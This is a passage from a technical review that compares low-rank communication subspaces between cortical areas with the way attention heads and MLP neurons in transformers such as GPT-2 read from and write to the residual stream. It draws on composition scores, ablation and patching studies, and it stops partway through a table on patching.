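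Karimi and Orlandi (2026), in another conference abstract, compared recordings from mice actively detecting changes in images with recordings during passive replay. They applied reduced-rank regression to data from 54 mice, covering six visual areas, the thalamus and the hippocampus. A few dimensions were enough to predict each target, and the amount of activity they predicted differed between the active and passive sessions. That amount would change if the subspace turned, the activity moved or the gain changed, so the comparison shows that engagement has an effect but can't distinguish between these explanations.

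### Letting a third variable change the link

All the studies that fit a separate subspace in each condition have the same weakness. They divide the data, and each fit is noisier for it. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, a 2026 preprint, instead fits one model in which a third variable z changes the link. The variable could be running speed, pupil size or the activity of another population. The weights from source to target become

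A + Σ (cᵢ·z) aᵢbᵢᵀ,

where A is the average link and each term in the sum is a "multiplicative interaction channel". In channel i, the source pattern aᵢ affects the target pattern bᵢ by an amount that depends on how strongly z lies along cᵢ.

A target neuron's activity might follow y = x1 + z·x2, where z is +1 when a mouse runs and −1 when it rests, equally often. Over the whole recording, x2 has no correlation with y and would be classed as private in an ordinary regression, even though it affects y as strongly as x1 does at every moment. Separate regressions give the direction (1, 1) for running and (1, −1) for rest, which are at right angles. In the preprint's simulation of a similar link, x2 on its own explained none of the target's variance, however strong the gating.

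The fit first removes whatever z alone predicts in the source and the target. It then estimates the average link A from what remains, and finally finds the channels in the part that A doesn't explain. The first step therefore removes any shift in average activity that follows z linearly. If only the source's variance along the subspace changes, A stays the same and no channel should appear.

The channels can then be sorted by whether their patterns lie inside the average subspace:

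| | Target pattern inside the average subspace | Target pattern outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Source pattern inside the average subspace | z reshapes the existing link; a gain change is the simplest case | The usual source patterns reach new target patterns |
| Source pattern outside it | Private source patterns start to affect the usual target patterns | z opens a new link |

A channel can both reshape the existing link and recruit private source dimensions. For example, if its source pattern is at 60 degrees to the average subspace and its target pattern lies inside the target's subspace, 25 per cent of its strength (cos²60°) reshapes the existing link and 75 per cent recruits private source dimensions.

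In simulations with 50 source neurons, a channel entirely inside the average subspace still appeared to recruit private dimensions. The subspace is small, so most directions lie outside it and almost any estimation error points outwards. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the result for randomly oriented channels. The same bias could make an unchanged subspace appear to have rotated in any study that estimates it separately in each condition. A study can control for this by comparing the angle between conditions with the angle between two fits to the same condition, as Iyer and colleagues did for blocks of stimuli.

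The number of observations the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, as with reduced-rank regression. Without the limit on rank, it would grow with the cube of the number of neurons. Sorting the data into bins of z and fitting each bin separately never explained as much as the method did, because finer bins soon had too few observations.

The researchers applied it to mice in which they imaged fibres from prefrontal cortex together with inhibitory neurons in visual cortex. Behavioural state changed which patterns of prefrontal fibre activity were associated with the visual activity, while the visual patterns stayed the same. The subspace therefore rotated on the source side only.

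A clear advantage of imaging the fibres is that every source signal comes from a neuron that reaches visual cortex, but unrecorded inputs are still a problem. If a third area's input to the visual neurons becomes more correlated with some prefrontal fibres when the mouse runs, the model will find a channel from those fibres, as in the example with h. The model also assumes that the weights change linearly with z, so it would mostly miss a link that is strongest at medium arousal and weak at both extremes.

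### Whether the findings conflict

The findings that seem to conflict most are that attention leaves the subspace unchanged and that subspaces rotate within a single flash. Much of the difference comes from the time windows and from what the researchers removed from the data first.

| Study | Time window | What happens to average responses | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinath and colleagues | One count over 200 milliseconds | The stimulus is always the same, so only fluctuations count | Two states of attention |
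| Iyer and colleagues | 10-millisecond bins, in windows of 50 milliseconds | The model includes the stimulus, but activity locked to its onset probably remains | Subspaces for different targets, at different times after the flash |
| Young and colleagues | 50-millisecond bins | Responses to place and speed remain | Strong and weak rhythms, and different behaviours |
| *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* | Simultaneous activity | The linear effect of behaviour is removed first | Different behavioural states |

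The attention study used 200-millisecond spike counts, each as long as four of the 50-millisecond windows in the mouse study. Any rotation of the subspace within those 200 milliseconds would average out, as it did when Iyer and colleagues pooled their windows and found a stable subspace. Their mice were also only watching gratings, which did not require rerouting signals. So the two findings are compatible, and Iyer and colleagues compare theirs with the attention result without claiming to refute it.

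Researchers still disagree about whether the weights change with the animal's state. The alignment that MacDowell and colleagues measured and the fixed readout that Ruff and Cohen describe support the view that the activity moves. The accuracy lost when attention models are swapped and the results from prefrontal fibres in mice suggest that the fitted weights change too. A fixed, nonlinear link between areas could produce both effects, because moving the average activity along a curve changes the slope that a linear regression measures. On present evidence, I think this is the most likely explanation for attention, where a monkey has to switch back and forth within minutes. I am less certain about the mouse fibres, since the animal's state affects so many inputs at once.

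## How transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

Much of the uncertainty about communication subspaces in cortex arises because researchers have to estimate the weights between areas from recorded activity. A transformer's weights are known exactly, so researchers can calculate, without running the model, which activity patterns a component responds to and which it can produce. Measuring how much the model uses the possible connections between components still requires recording its activity and intervening on it.

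### One vector that every component shares

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that many of these studies use, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, then passes through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions, and 3,072 multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons, which work on one position at a time. Every head and neuron computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

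At any point, the stream at one position is therefore an exact sum:

x = token vector + position vector + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …,

with one Δ for each component that has already acted. The activity space here has one axis per entry of the stream, and all 144 heads and 36,864 neurons share its 768 dimensions. "Reading" means multiplying the stream by fixed weights, and "writing" means adding a vector to it.

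The model also normalises the stream before each read. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that most of this normalisation is a fixed linear map that can be merged into the reading weights. The rest is a constant shift and one scaling factor per position. The scaling factor changes the strength of a read but not its direction.

### Why a head's matrices have a rank of at most 64

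An attention head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, each with 768 rows and 64 columns. From the stream vector x at a position, it computes three lists of 64 numbers: the query W_Qᵀx, the key W_Kᵀx and the value W_Vᵀx. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets how much weight a_ij the head gives to position j when it updates position i. The head averages the values using these weights and converts the result back into a stream vector with W_O:

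Δ_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_Vᵀ x_j.

The product W_O W_Vᵀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because everything it passes on goes through 64 numbers. It has the same form as the low-rank link between two cortical areas, with W_V in the role of U and W_O in the role of V. The product's null space has at least 704 dimensions, and activity along them doesn't affect the content that the head moves. The head's write subspace is the span of W_O's columns, which also has at most 64 dimensions.

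The query and key matrices, like the value matrix, can each read at most 64 dimensions of the stream. The three matrices can select different directions, so a head can respond to up to 192 dimensions in total. The designers set these limits when they chose the head width, so a rank of 64 is not evidence of what the model learned. A trained head might concentrate its weights on far fewer directions.

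An MLP neuron reads one direction r and writes one direction w. It computes a = rᵀx, passes a through a non-linear function g, and adds g(a)·w to the stream. For example, suppose the stream has three entries, r = (1, 1, 0), w = (0, 0, 1), and g leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the stream is (5, 3, 2), then a = 8 and the stream becomes (5, 3, 10). Adding (1, −1, 0) to the original stream gives (6, 2, 2), for which a is still 8, so that direction is private with respect to this neuron. But a layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so together they can read and write the whole stream.

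### Three ways for one head to affect a later one

A later head takes in an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues distinguished these routes in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021):

- **Query composition:** the earlier head's output changes what the later head looks for at a position.
- **Key composition:** the earlier head's output changes how a position matches the queries of later positions.
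- **Value composition:** the earlier head's output changes the content that the later head moves.

The query and key routes follow from the attention score, which is proportional to x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j. Wang splits each stream vector into the earlier head's contribution and the rest, then expands the product into four terms. The earlier head's contribution is absent from one term and appears on the key side, the query side, or both sides in the other three. After normalisation, the term with it on both sides is never stronger than either one-sided route, so it needs no separate category.

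Key composition occurs in induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on lists of items with labels. The first head copies each item to the position of the label that follows it. The second head computes its keys from this copy, so when an item appears again at the end of the list, the head attends to the label that followed the item earlier and retrieves it.

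This model uses only four subspaces of its residual stream, which hold the original token and position vectors, the first head's output, the second head's output, and whatever the second head retrieves from the first head's output. Each has up to 64 dimensions, because the model has 32 tokens and 32 positions. The first head's channel to the second has to distinguish every possible item, so it can't be very low-dimensional.

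### Measuring a match from the weights

Elhage and colleagues also introduced the composition score, which measures how far one component's write directions match another's read directions. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, W is the earlier head's W_O W_Vᵀ. R is the later head's W_O W_Vᵀ for value composition, W_Q W_Kᵀ for key composition, and the transpose of W_Q W_Kᵀ for query composition. The score cannot exceed 1 because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, as *formalizing composition*, a post on the LessWrong forum, explains.

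Wang, who calls the score the coupling coefficient, rewrites its square as a weighted average:

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl.

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions.

Suppose a writer puts 80 per cent of its squared weight on direction e1 and 20 per cent on e2, and a reader puts 90 per cent on e1 and 10 per cent on e3. The three directions are at right angles, so only e1, which both use, contributes to the squared score. That score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and C is about 0.85. If the reader put its 90 per cent on e2 instead, the squared score would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the writer or the reader were randomly oriented, the squared score would average 1/768, or about 0.0013, however the weight was divided among directions.

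The score depends on both how well the weights match and how concentrated they are. If a writer and a reader use the same 64 dimensions and spread their squared weight evenly over them, everything the writer sends reaches the reader, but C² is only 64 × (1/64)², or about 0.016. A perfectly matched pair with squared weight spread evenly over all 768 dimensions scores exactly the chance level. A score near 1 therefore shows a link of about one dimension, while a low score can mean either a broad link or no link.

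The score also ignores how much activity varies along each direction. Truncating a matrix of regression weights has the same weakness, because it favours a large weight on a low-variance direction over a smaller weight on a high-variance one.

### One or two dimensions between named heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) was the first close test of whether heads in a trained language model affect one another through a few directions. It used a task whose circuit in GPT-2 small was already known from other researchers' work. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" appeared earlier, inhibition heads use this signal to turn a mover head's attention away from "John", and the mover head copies the name it attends to.

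Composition scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify this circuit, since pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components and scored each component separately.

| Route | Writer and reader (layer.head) | Components that stood out |
|---|---|---|
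| Query composition | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to mover head 9.9 | Usually one per inhibition head |
| Value composition | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads | Two |
| Key composition | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 | None |

One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. A rough calculation shows why such a component can be hard to detect from a score for the whole head. Suppose a writer's 64 components have equal weight, one of them matches a direction that carries 10 per cent of the reader's squared weight, and the others match only at chance, about 0.0013. The matching component alone has a squared score of about 0.1, or 77 times chance, but the whole head's is about 0.1/64 + 0.0013 = 0.0029, or about twice chance.

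Merullo and colleagues do not explain why the key route had no outlier. One plausible reason is that it carries more information. An inhibition head indicates one of two names, which takes one dimension, while a previous-token head indicates which of thousands of tokens came before. A channel with many dimensions of similar strength would also have no outlier, so the lack of one does not show that the two heads are unconnected.

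They then tested the channels by editing the weights and measuring the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. In another test, they kept only one component in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring component, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. The direction a head writes to most strongly was therefore not the one that most affected the mover head's attention, much as V1's dominant dimensions were not the ones that best predicted V2.

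In a third test, they replaced the output of an inhibition head with a point on the line its chosen component writes to. Moving the point along the line switched the mover head's attention between the first and second name, regardless of which was correct. The line therefore carries a name's position (first or second), not the name itself. Doing the same with random heads or other components had no such effect.

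Interventions on a subspace can mislead because they may activate directions that the model does not normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the activity in these subspaces between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap reduced the model's average preference for the correct name by 97.5 per cent and changed its answer in 35 per cent of cases. Swapping along a single direction optimised for this purpose reduced the preference by 111.5 per cent and changed the answer in 45.1 per cent of cases.

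A narrow channel may also limit what the model can do. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of 3 to 20 objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. Three inhibition components span a three-dimensional space in which different regions steer the mover head to different positions in the list. As the list grew, the regions shrank, and beyond about nine objects they broke up. Placing the activity in the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The researchers used the right answer to choose the region, so the gain shows that the channel can steer the model's choice, but it doesn't show that the model could find the answer by using the channel better.

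The method also found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, a model of comparable size, where one inhibition head affects a mover head mainly through a single component. In GPT-2, it suggested that head 8.3, which attends to nouns that suit the current verb, such as "book" after "reading", also influences the mover head. Adding head 8.3's output direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to such words only from 9 to 12 per cent on average, and the effect was inconsistent. High scores can therefore help locate a possible influence, but they don't show what it does or how strong it is.

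A model can solve the task without such a chain of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly, although heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output. A model with two layers and one head in each relied mainly on query and key composition. The narrow channels in GPT-2 are therefore part of the solution that one model learned from ordinary text, and the task does not require them.

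### A map of every pair

Later studies have moved from single pairs of heads to larger groups, and Wang describes three from 2026. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by how closely their subspaces match. Xu grouped heads that are active together and tested the groups by disabling them. Tang and colleagues found that about 70 dimensions of the residual stream carry most of the effect of in-context task information in Llama-3-8B, far more than the one or two that Merullo and colleagues found between single heads.

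In a study from August 2026, Wang uses the weights alone to calculate the composition score for every pair of writer and reader, including heads, neurons and the matrices that handle the model's input and output. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B, the largest of the seven models, has about 130 billion. For each pair of heads, Wang compares the squared score with the scores expected if one head's subspace had a random orientation.

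Between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs were above chance for key composition and 34 per cent were below. For value composition, 25 per cent were above and 65 per cent were below, so most pairs write and read along directions closer to right angles than expected by chance. Before training, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs lay beyond two standard deviations on either side. In Pythia-160m, 61 per cent of pairs were above chance for key composition after 1,000 training steps and almost none were below, though pairs below chance became common later.

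A match can be many standard deviations above chance and still be weak. For one pair of heads in GPT-2, Wang reports that a score of zero would lie 36 standard deviations below chance. Chance is a squared score of about 0.0013, so one standard deviation is about 0.00004. The pair's actual score was 15.7 standard deviations above chance, or about 0.0019, which is only 1.4 times the chance level. The 70 to 89 per cent therefore shows that training shapes how heads are oriented towards one another, but not that most pairs exchange much information.

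Wang uses a stricter standard to decide which pairs count as connected, comparing each pair's score with those of other pairs of the same kind separated by the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads (3.7 per cent) met this standard. The connected heads formed five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

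Head 4.11 was the highest-ranked key writer to every induction head, including 5.5. Merullo and colleagues found that no single component stood out in the connection from 4.11 to 5.5, which fits a channel spread over many dimensions.

In GPT-2 small, 2,066 of the 623 million neuron pairs also had a cosine of at least 0.5 between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction, where chance predicts none. On ordinary text, the activities of the two neurons in these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Most neuron pairs align no more than chance predicts.

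### Removing a community of heads

To test whether the induction community matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second block only by copying from the first, so Wang measured copying as the drop in prediction error from the first block to the second. Wang then froze the output of every head in the community at its average, so that it no longer depended on the input. This removed 94.7 per cent of the copying in GPT-2 small, compared with about 2 per cent for random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9 per cent, which suggests that many of the heads can substitute for one another.

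| Model | Heads in the community | Copying removed by freezing the community | Removed by random heads matched by layer | Removed by the same number of heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
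| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100 per cent mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The evidence is clearest for GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-Neo, freezing random heads did almost as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads. That is too many to find a separate set with the same number in each layer, so the layer-matched controls included half of the community.

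Freezing a head stops all its influence on the rest of the model, including influence that doesn't pass through the connections in the map. Like silencing a whole cortical area, the experiment shows that these heads together matter for copying, but it doesn't show that they depend on the channels the scores identified.

### Deleting two directions of the stream

Wang also looked for directions of the stream that many heads use. The method adds up how strongly each direction couples to every head's matrices and to the input and output matrices, and finds the ten directions with the greatest total. From these it takes the two that carry the most information about position relative to the token, because copying relies on position. For the Pythia models, which have no position vectors to inspect, this step also uses recorded activity.

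Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying in six models. The table compares this with deleting the two leading principal components of the stream's activity. It also gives the rise in prediction error on ordinary text, in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| Model | Copying removed by deleting Wang's two directions | Rise in error on ordinary text | Copying removed by deleting the top two principal components | Rise in error on ordinary text |
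|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent of the copying, so the effect depends on the choice of directions. But deleting the two chosen directions also damaged other abilities. A 1.6-nat rise in loss cuts the typical probability the model gives the correct next token to about a fifth. A rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves a model about as inaccurate as guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The Pythia results therefore show that the two directions are important to prediction in general, but are little evidence that they have a specific role in copying.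 The evidence for a specific role is stronger in GPT-2 small and large, where deleting the principal components did far more general damage than deleting the two directions.

The two directions also differ from a communication subspace between two components, because many heads share them and the directions may carry signals between many pairs of components.

Wang is the map's only author, and the models have at most 6.9 billion parameters. The main interventions test only in-context copying. Wang notes that the map shows which connections the weights allow, not which signals the model sends on a given input. A component whose output never varies along a matching direction sends no signal through it. The Pythia scores for queries and keys need further caution because these models rotate queries and keys according to the distance between two tokens, which Merullo and colleagues considered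 an obstacle to calculating these scores. Wang's formula omits the rotation, so it strictly describes a token attending to its own position. The rotation does not change which dimensions a head reads, but it does change how much weight each of them has.

### How many dimensions components use

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions a whole layer's output occupies. They recorded 10 million activity vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. They calculated the effective rank, which is high when activity is spread evenly across many dimensions, and counted how many of the leading dimensions the model needs for its predictions.

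| Activity | Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Combined output of the attention heads | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Combined output of the MLP neurons | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The percentages were similar across layers, data sets and several families of models. Attention outputs are low-dimensional only by comparison, since they still occupy about 1,600 of 4,096 dimensions (39 per cent). Together, the later components also use almost every dimension of the MLP output, so few of those dimensions are private with respect to the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank of the attention output largely to the weights that write it into the stream, and suggest that the write subspaces of different heads overlap.

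These findings are compatible with the one- or two-dimensional channels described by Merullo and colleagues. The residual stream can carry activity in thousands of dimensions while any two heads share only a few of them, just as activity in V1 can have many more dimensions than the subspace that links it to V2.

Other studies report much smaller numbers, partly because they use different measures. Wang and colleagues compute the effective rank from the singular values of the activity, which are proportional to standard deviations, so weak dimensions count for a lot. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest dimension. It finds that the stable rank of the queries, keys and values stays low in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For example, activity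 with a variance of 100 along one dimension and 1 along each of 99 others has a stable rank of about 2, a participation ratio of about 4 and an effective rank of about 88.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined one bottleneck layer in each of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the attention output raised the stream's effective rank by about 5 per cent, and adding the MLP output lowered it by about 7 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide, at 1 to 11 per cent and 2 to 13 per cent respectively. Attention can raise the stream's effective rank even though its own output has lower rank, because adding activity along a few weak dimensions of the stream makes the stream's variance more even.

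*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares the subspaces that components read and write in a small transformer with a 128-dimensional stream. It takes the 11 leading directions that each component reads or writes and averages the cosines of the angles between the resulting subspaces. The average was 0.92 between what attention writes and what the MLP neurons read, and 0.89 between what the neurons write and what the unembedding reads. It was 0.33 between the neurons' own read and write subspaces, little more than the 0.29 or less expected for random subspaces. The neurons therefore read from one set of directions and write to a largely different one. The match between what attention writes and what the neurons read was also high in models that had not learned to generalise, so it alone does not show that a model has found a good solution.

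Directions that a model rarely uses can still affect it. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) measured the values in each head of a model's final layer and found that, in most heads, fewer than half of the dimensions held 90 per cent of the variance. It then added trained prefix vectors to improve the model's reasoning without changing its weights. About 80 per cent of the prefixes' strength lay outside the dimensions the values normally occupy. A recording of the unmodified model would have given little weight to these outside dimensions, but the head's output matrix can still carry activity along them into the residual stream.

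## How far the comparison between cortex and transformers holds

The algebra of communication subspaces applies to both cortex and transformers, because a low-rank link has a null space whether it consists of synapses or of weights. Neuroscientists' claims about cortex go beyond the algebra to cover how many dimensions a link uses, whether different targets depend on different dimensions, whether those dimensions are the dominant ones, how an animal reroutes signals, and what happens to the rest of the activity. Researchers can check each claim in a transformer, where some hold better than others.

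Low rank in a transformer is partly a design choice, because the head width limits each attention head in GPT-2 small to rank 64. The low rank of the V1–V2 link is an experimental result, since Semedo and colleagues could have found about 22 dimensions with their regression but found about two. Merullo and colleagues found a comparable result in GPT-2, where certain heads communicate through one or two of a possible 64 dimensions.

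V1 and V2 also have separate activity spaces, each with its own neurons as axes. Their patterns therefore can't be compared by angle, and only the synapses determine which V1 pattern drives which V2 pattern. A transformer's components share the residual stream, so two of them are connected whenever one writes along a direction that the other reads. The transformer's weights are known, but how much activity passes through them is an open question, whereas in cortex the connections themselves are uncertain.

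### How many dimensions a link uses

Cortex and transformers both have links with very few dimensions, but the number of dimensions in a transformer depends on what one treats as an area. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, studied the task in which GPT-2 small must choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activity along it between two inputs changes the model's answer in a predicted way. They trained the direction to carry the position of the repeated name (first or second).

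| Where the trained direction lay | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 8 | about 70% |
| Combined output of layer 8's attention heads | about 48% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | under 20% |
| Any single head of layer 8 | 0% |

The signal fits in one dimension of the residual stream, but many heads contribute to it, much as many V1 neurons contribute to one pattern of V1 activity. Merullo and colleagues could still detect the effect of single heads because they measured a mover head's attention, which can shift without changing the model's answer.

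Other links in transformers, such as the one from a previous-token head to an induction head, probably use many dimensions. Nobody has reported such a link between cortical areas, but a regression on a hundred neurons, fitted to one stimulus at a time, would be very unlikely to detect one.

### Whether different readers use different dimensions

GPT-2 small's residual stream has room for only twelve separate 64-dimensional subspaces, the number of heads in one layer. The model has 144 heads with three reading matrices each, so their read subspaces have to overlap. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa et al., 2026) ranks heads using a measure of this overlap that depends only on directions, because the composition score can give too much weight to a few strong directions. The measure is based on the angles between two subspaces. Adding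 up the squared cosines of those angles gives an overlap of 64 × 64/768, or about 5.3 out of 64, for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the stream. Two random planes in the space of 100 V1 neurons overlap by only 0.04 out of 2, so cortex has far more room for separate channels.

There is some evidence that attention heads read different dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the subspaces that heads in one layer of a language model read and write, weighting the dimensions by how much the model's activity uses them. The read subspace of the head that attends most strongly to the previous token overlapped with those of two other heads about as much as random subspaces would, and much less with those of the rest. The write subspaces were slightly less distinct. The paper calls these effects very weak.

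In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, the heads of layer 0 write along directions that the heads of layers 1 to 7 read less than chance would predict. The heads of layers 10 and 11 and the unembedding read these directions strongly. Even where heads overlap less than chance, the effect is mild. For key composition, the typical pair below chance scored 8 standard deviations below it. If zero overlap lies 36 standard deviations below chance for such a pair, it still has 78 per cent of the chance overlap.

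Other results point towards shared dimensions. Deleting two directions of the residual stream stopped most copying in six models, so many heads depend on the same directions. In the small networks of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the MLP neurons read almost exactly the subspace that attention writes. In cortex, the V1 patterns that predict V2 activity overlap heavily with those that predict other V1 neurons. In both systems, different readers of the same population use partly overlapping dimensions.

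### Whether the communicated dimensions are the dominant ones

In V1, the dimensions with the most variance were not the best predictors of V2 activity. GPT-2 shows an extreme version of this mismatch. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that the variance of the final layer's activity is so concentrated that its participation ratio is 1.4 in GPT-2 small and 1.17 in GPT-2 medium. Pushing the activity along the eight directions of largest variance moved the output only about a fifth as far as pushing it along eight random directions.

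Many dimensions matter in GPT-2, though. When the researchers kept only the 32 leading principal components, its perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction equally hard.) They conclude that the model's function is spread across hundreds of low-variance directions. The communicated dimensions in V1 were also low in variance, but there were few of them.

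In Wang's deletion experiments, removing the top two principal components from the stream badly damaged prediction, which seems to contradict this result. But a push adds to existing activity, while Wang's deletion sets the activity along a direction to zero at every layer. In five of six models, the top two principal components nearly coincided with the two individual entries of the stream with the largest values. If those entries are always large, setting them to zero would change the normalisation of all the others. This probably accounts for some of the damage, and it would mean that the dominant dimensions matter to GPT-2 more as a fixed background than as a signal.

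The two directions that Wang chose from the weights also differ from the dominant ones. Two cosines measure how closely Wang's plane aligns with the plane of the top two principal components, and a cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide. The second cosine never exceeded 0.35 in any model, so at least one of the directions that copying depends on lies mostly outside the dominant plane. The GPT-2 results support the cortical claim, but GPT-2's variance is so concentrated that it may not be a good model for V1.

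### Whether the activity or the link changes

A trained transformer uses the same weights for every input, so the subspaces connecting its components can't rotate as a cortical subspace might. Any rerouting has to come from changes in activity. In the clearest case, GPT-2's inhibition signal, moving the activity along one direction in the residual stream switched a mover head's attention from one name to the other. A fixed one-dimensional subspace is therefore enough to redirect a signal in a trained network.

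Heads also reroute signals by changing how much weight they give each token position. Wang points out that the matrices that determine which dimensions a head reads and writes stay frozen, but the head recalculates these weights on every pass. The same pattern at an earlier position can therefore affect a later position strongly or hardly at all. This resembles a change of gain, and the nearest idea in the cortical literature is the multiplicative interaction channel.

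Linear regressions fitted separately to a transformer's activations on two kinds of text would probably find different links between the same components, even though the transformer's weights are the same. In cortex, the weights could also change, because synapses can strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes.

### Activity that no reader uses

In the residual stream, as in cortex, whether activity is private depends on which downstream reader is considered. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that no later component reads. They found none, even when they considered only the queries of the later heads. The queries of those 36 heads can read up to 36 × 64 = 2,304 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. But the queries of the three heads that copy the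 name in the two-name task span only 192 dimensions, so the other 576 are private with respect to them.

The closest counterpart in transformers to exactly private dimensions is inside the MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 hidden neurons write to the residual stream through a 768 × 3,072 output matrix. This matrix has rank at most 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. No other component reads the hidden layer, so activity in the null space has no effect on the rest of the network.

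This private activity can still carry information, as it can in cortex. Makelov and colleagues argue, with some experimental support, that two kinds of input that are easy to tell apart in the stream usually remain so in the null-space part of the hidden activity. A researcher could therefore decode a feature of the text from activity that never influences the output.

Private activity can have a later use in a cortical area but not in the hidden layer of an MLP. V1 neurons connect to one another, so a private pattern can turn into one that affects V2 a moment later. Hidden neurons in an MLP don't connect to one another and act only once per token, so their private activity is a by-product of having four times as many neurons as output dimensions.

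### How a patch can succeed through a private direction

Researchers often test whether a direction carries a feature by patching. They run a model on input A and input B, and during the run on B they replace the activity along the direction with its value from the run on A:

h_new = h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B)v,

where h_A and h_B are the two activity vectors and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the model then answers as it would on A, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the feature. Makelov and colleagues show that this does not follow.

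Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons with activities (x, 0, x), and an output of 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3. The output always equals x, which reaches it through neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is private. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but its activity is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

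| Direction patched | Hidden activity after the patch | Output |
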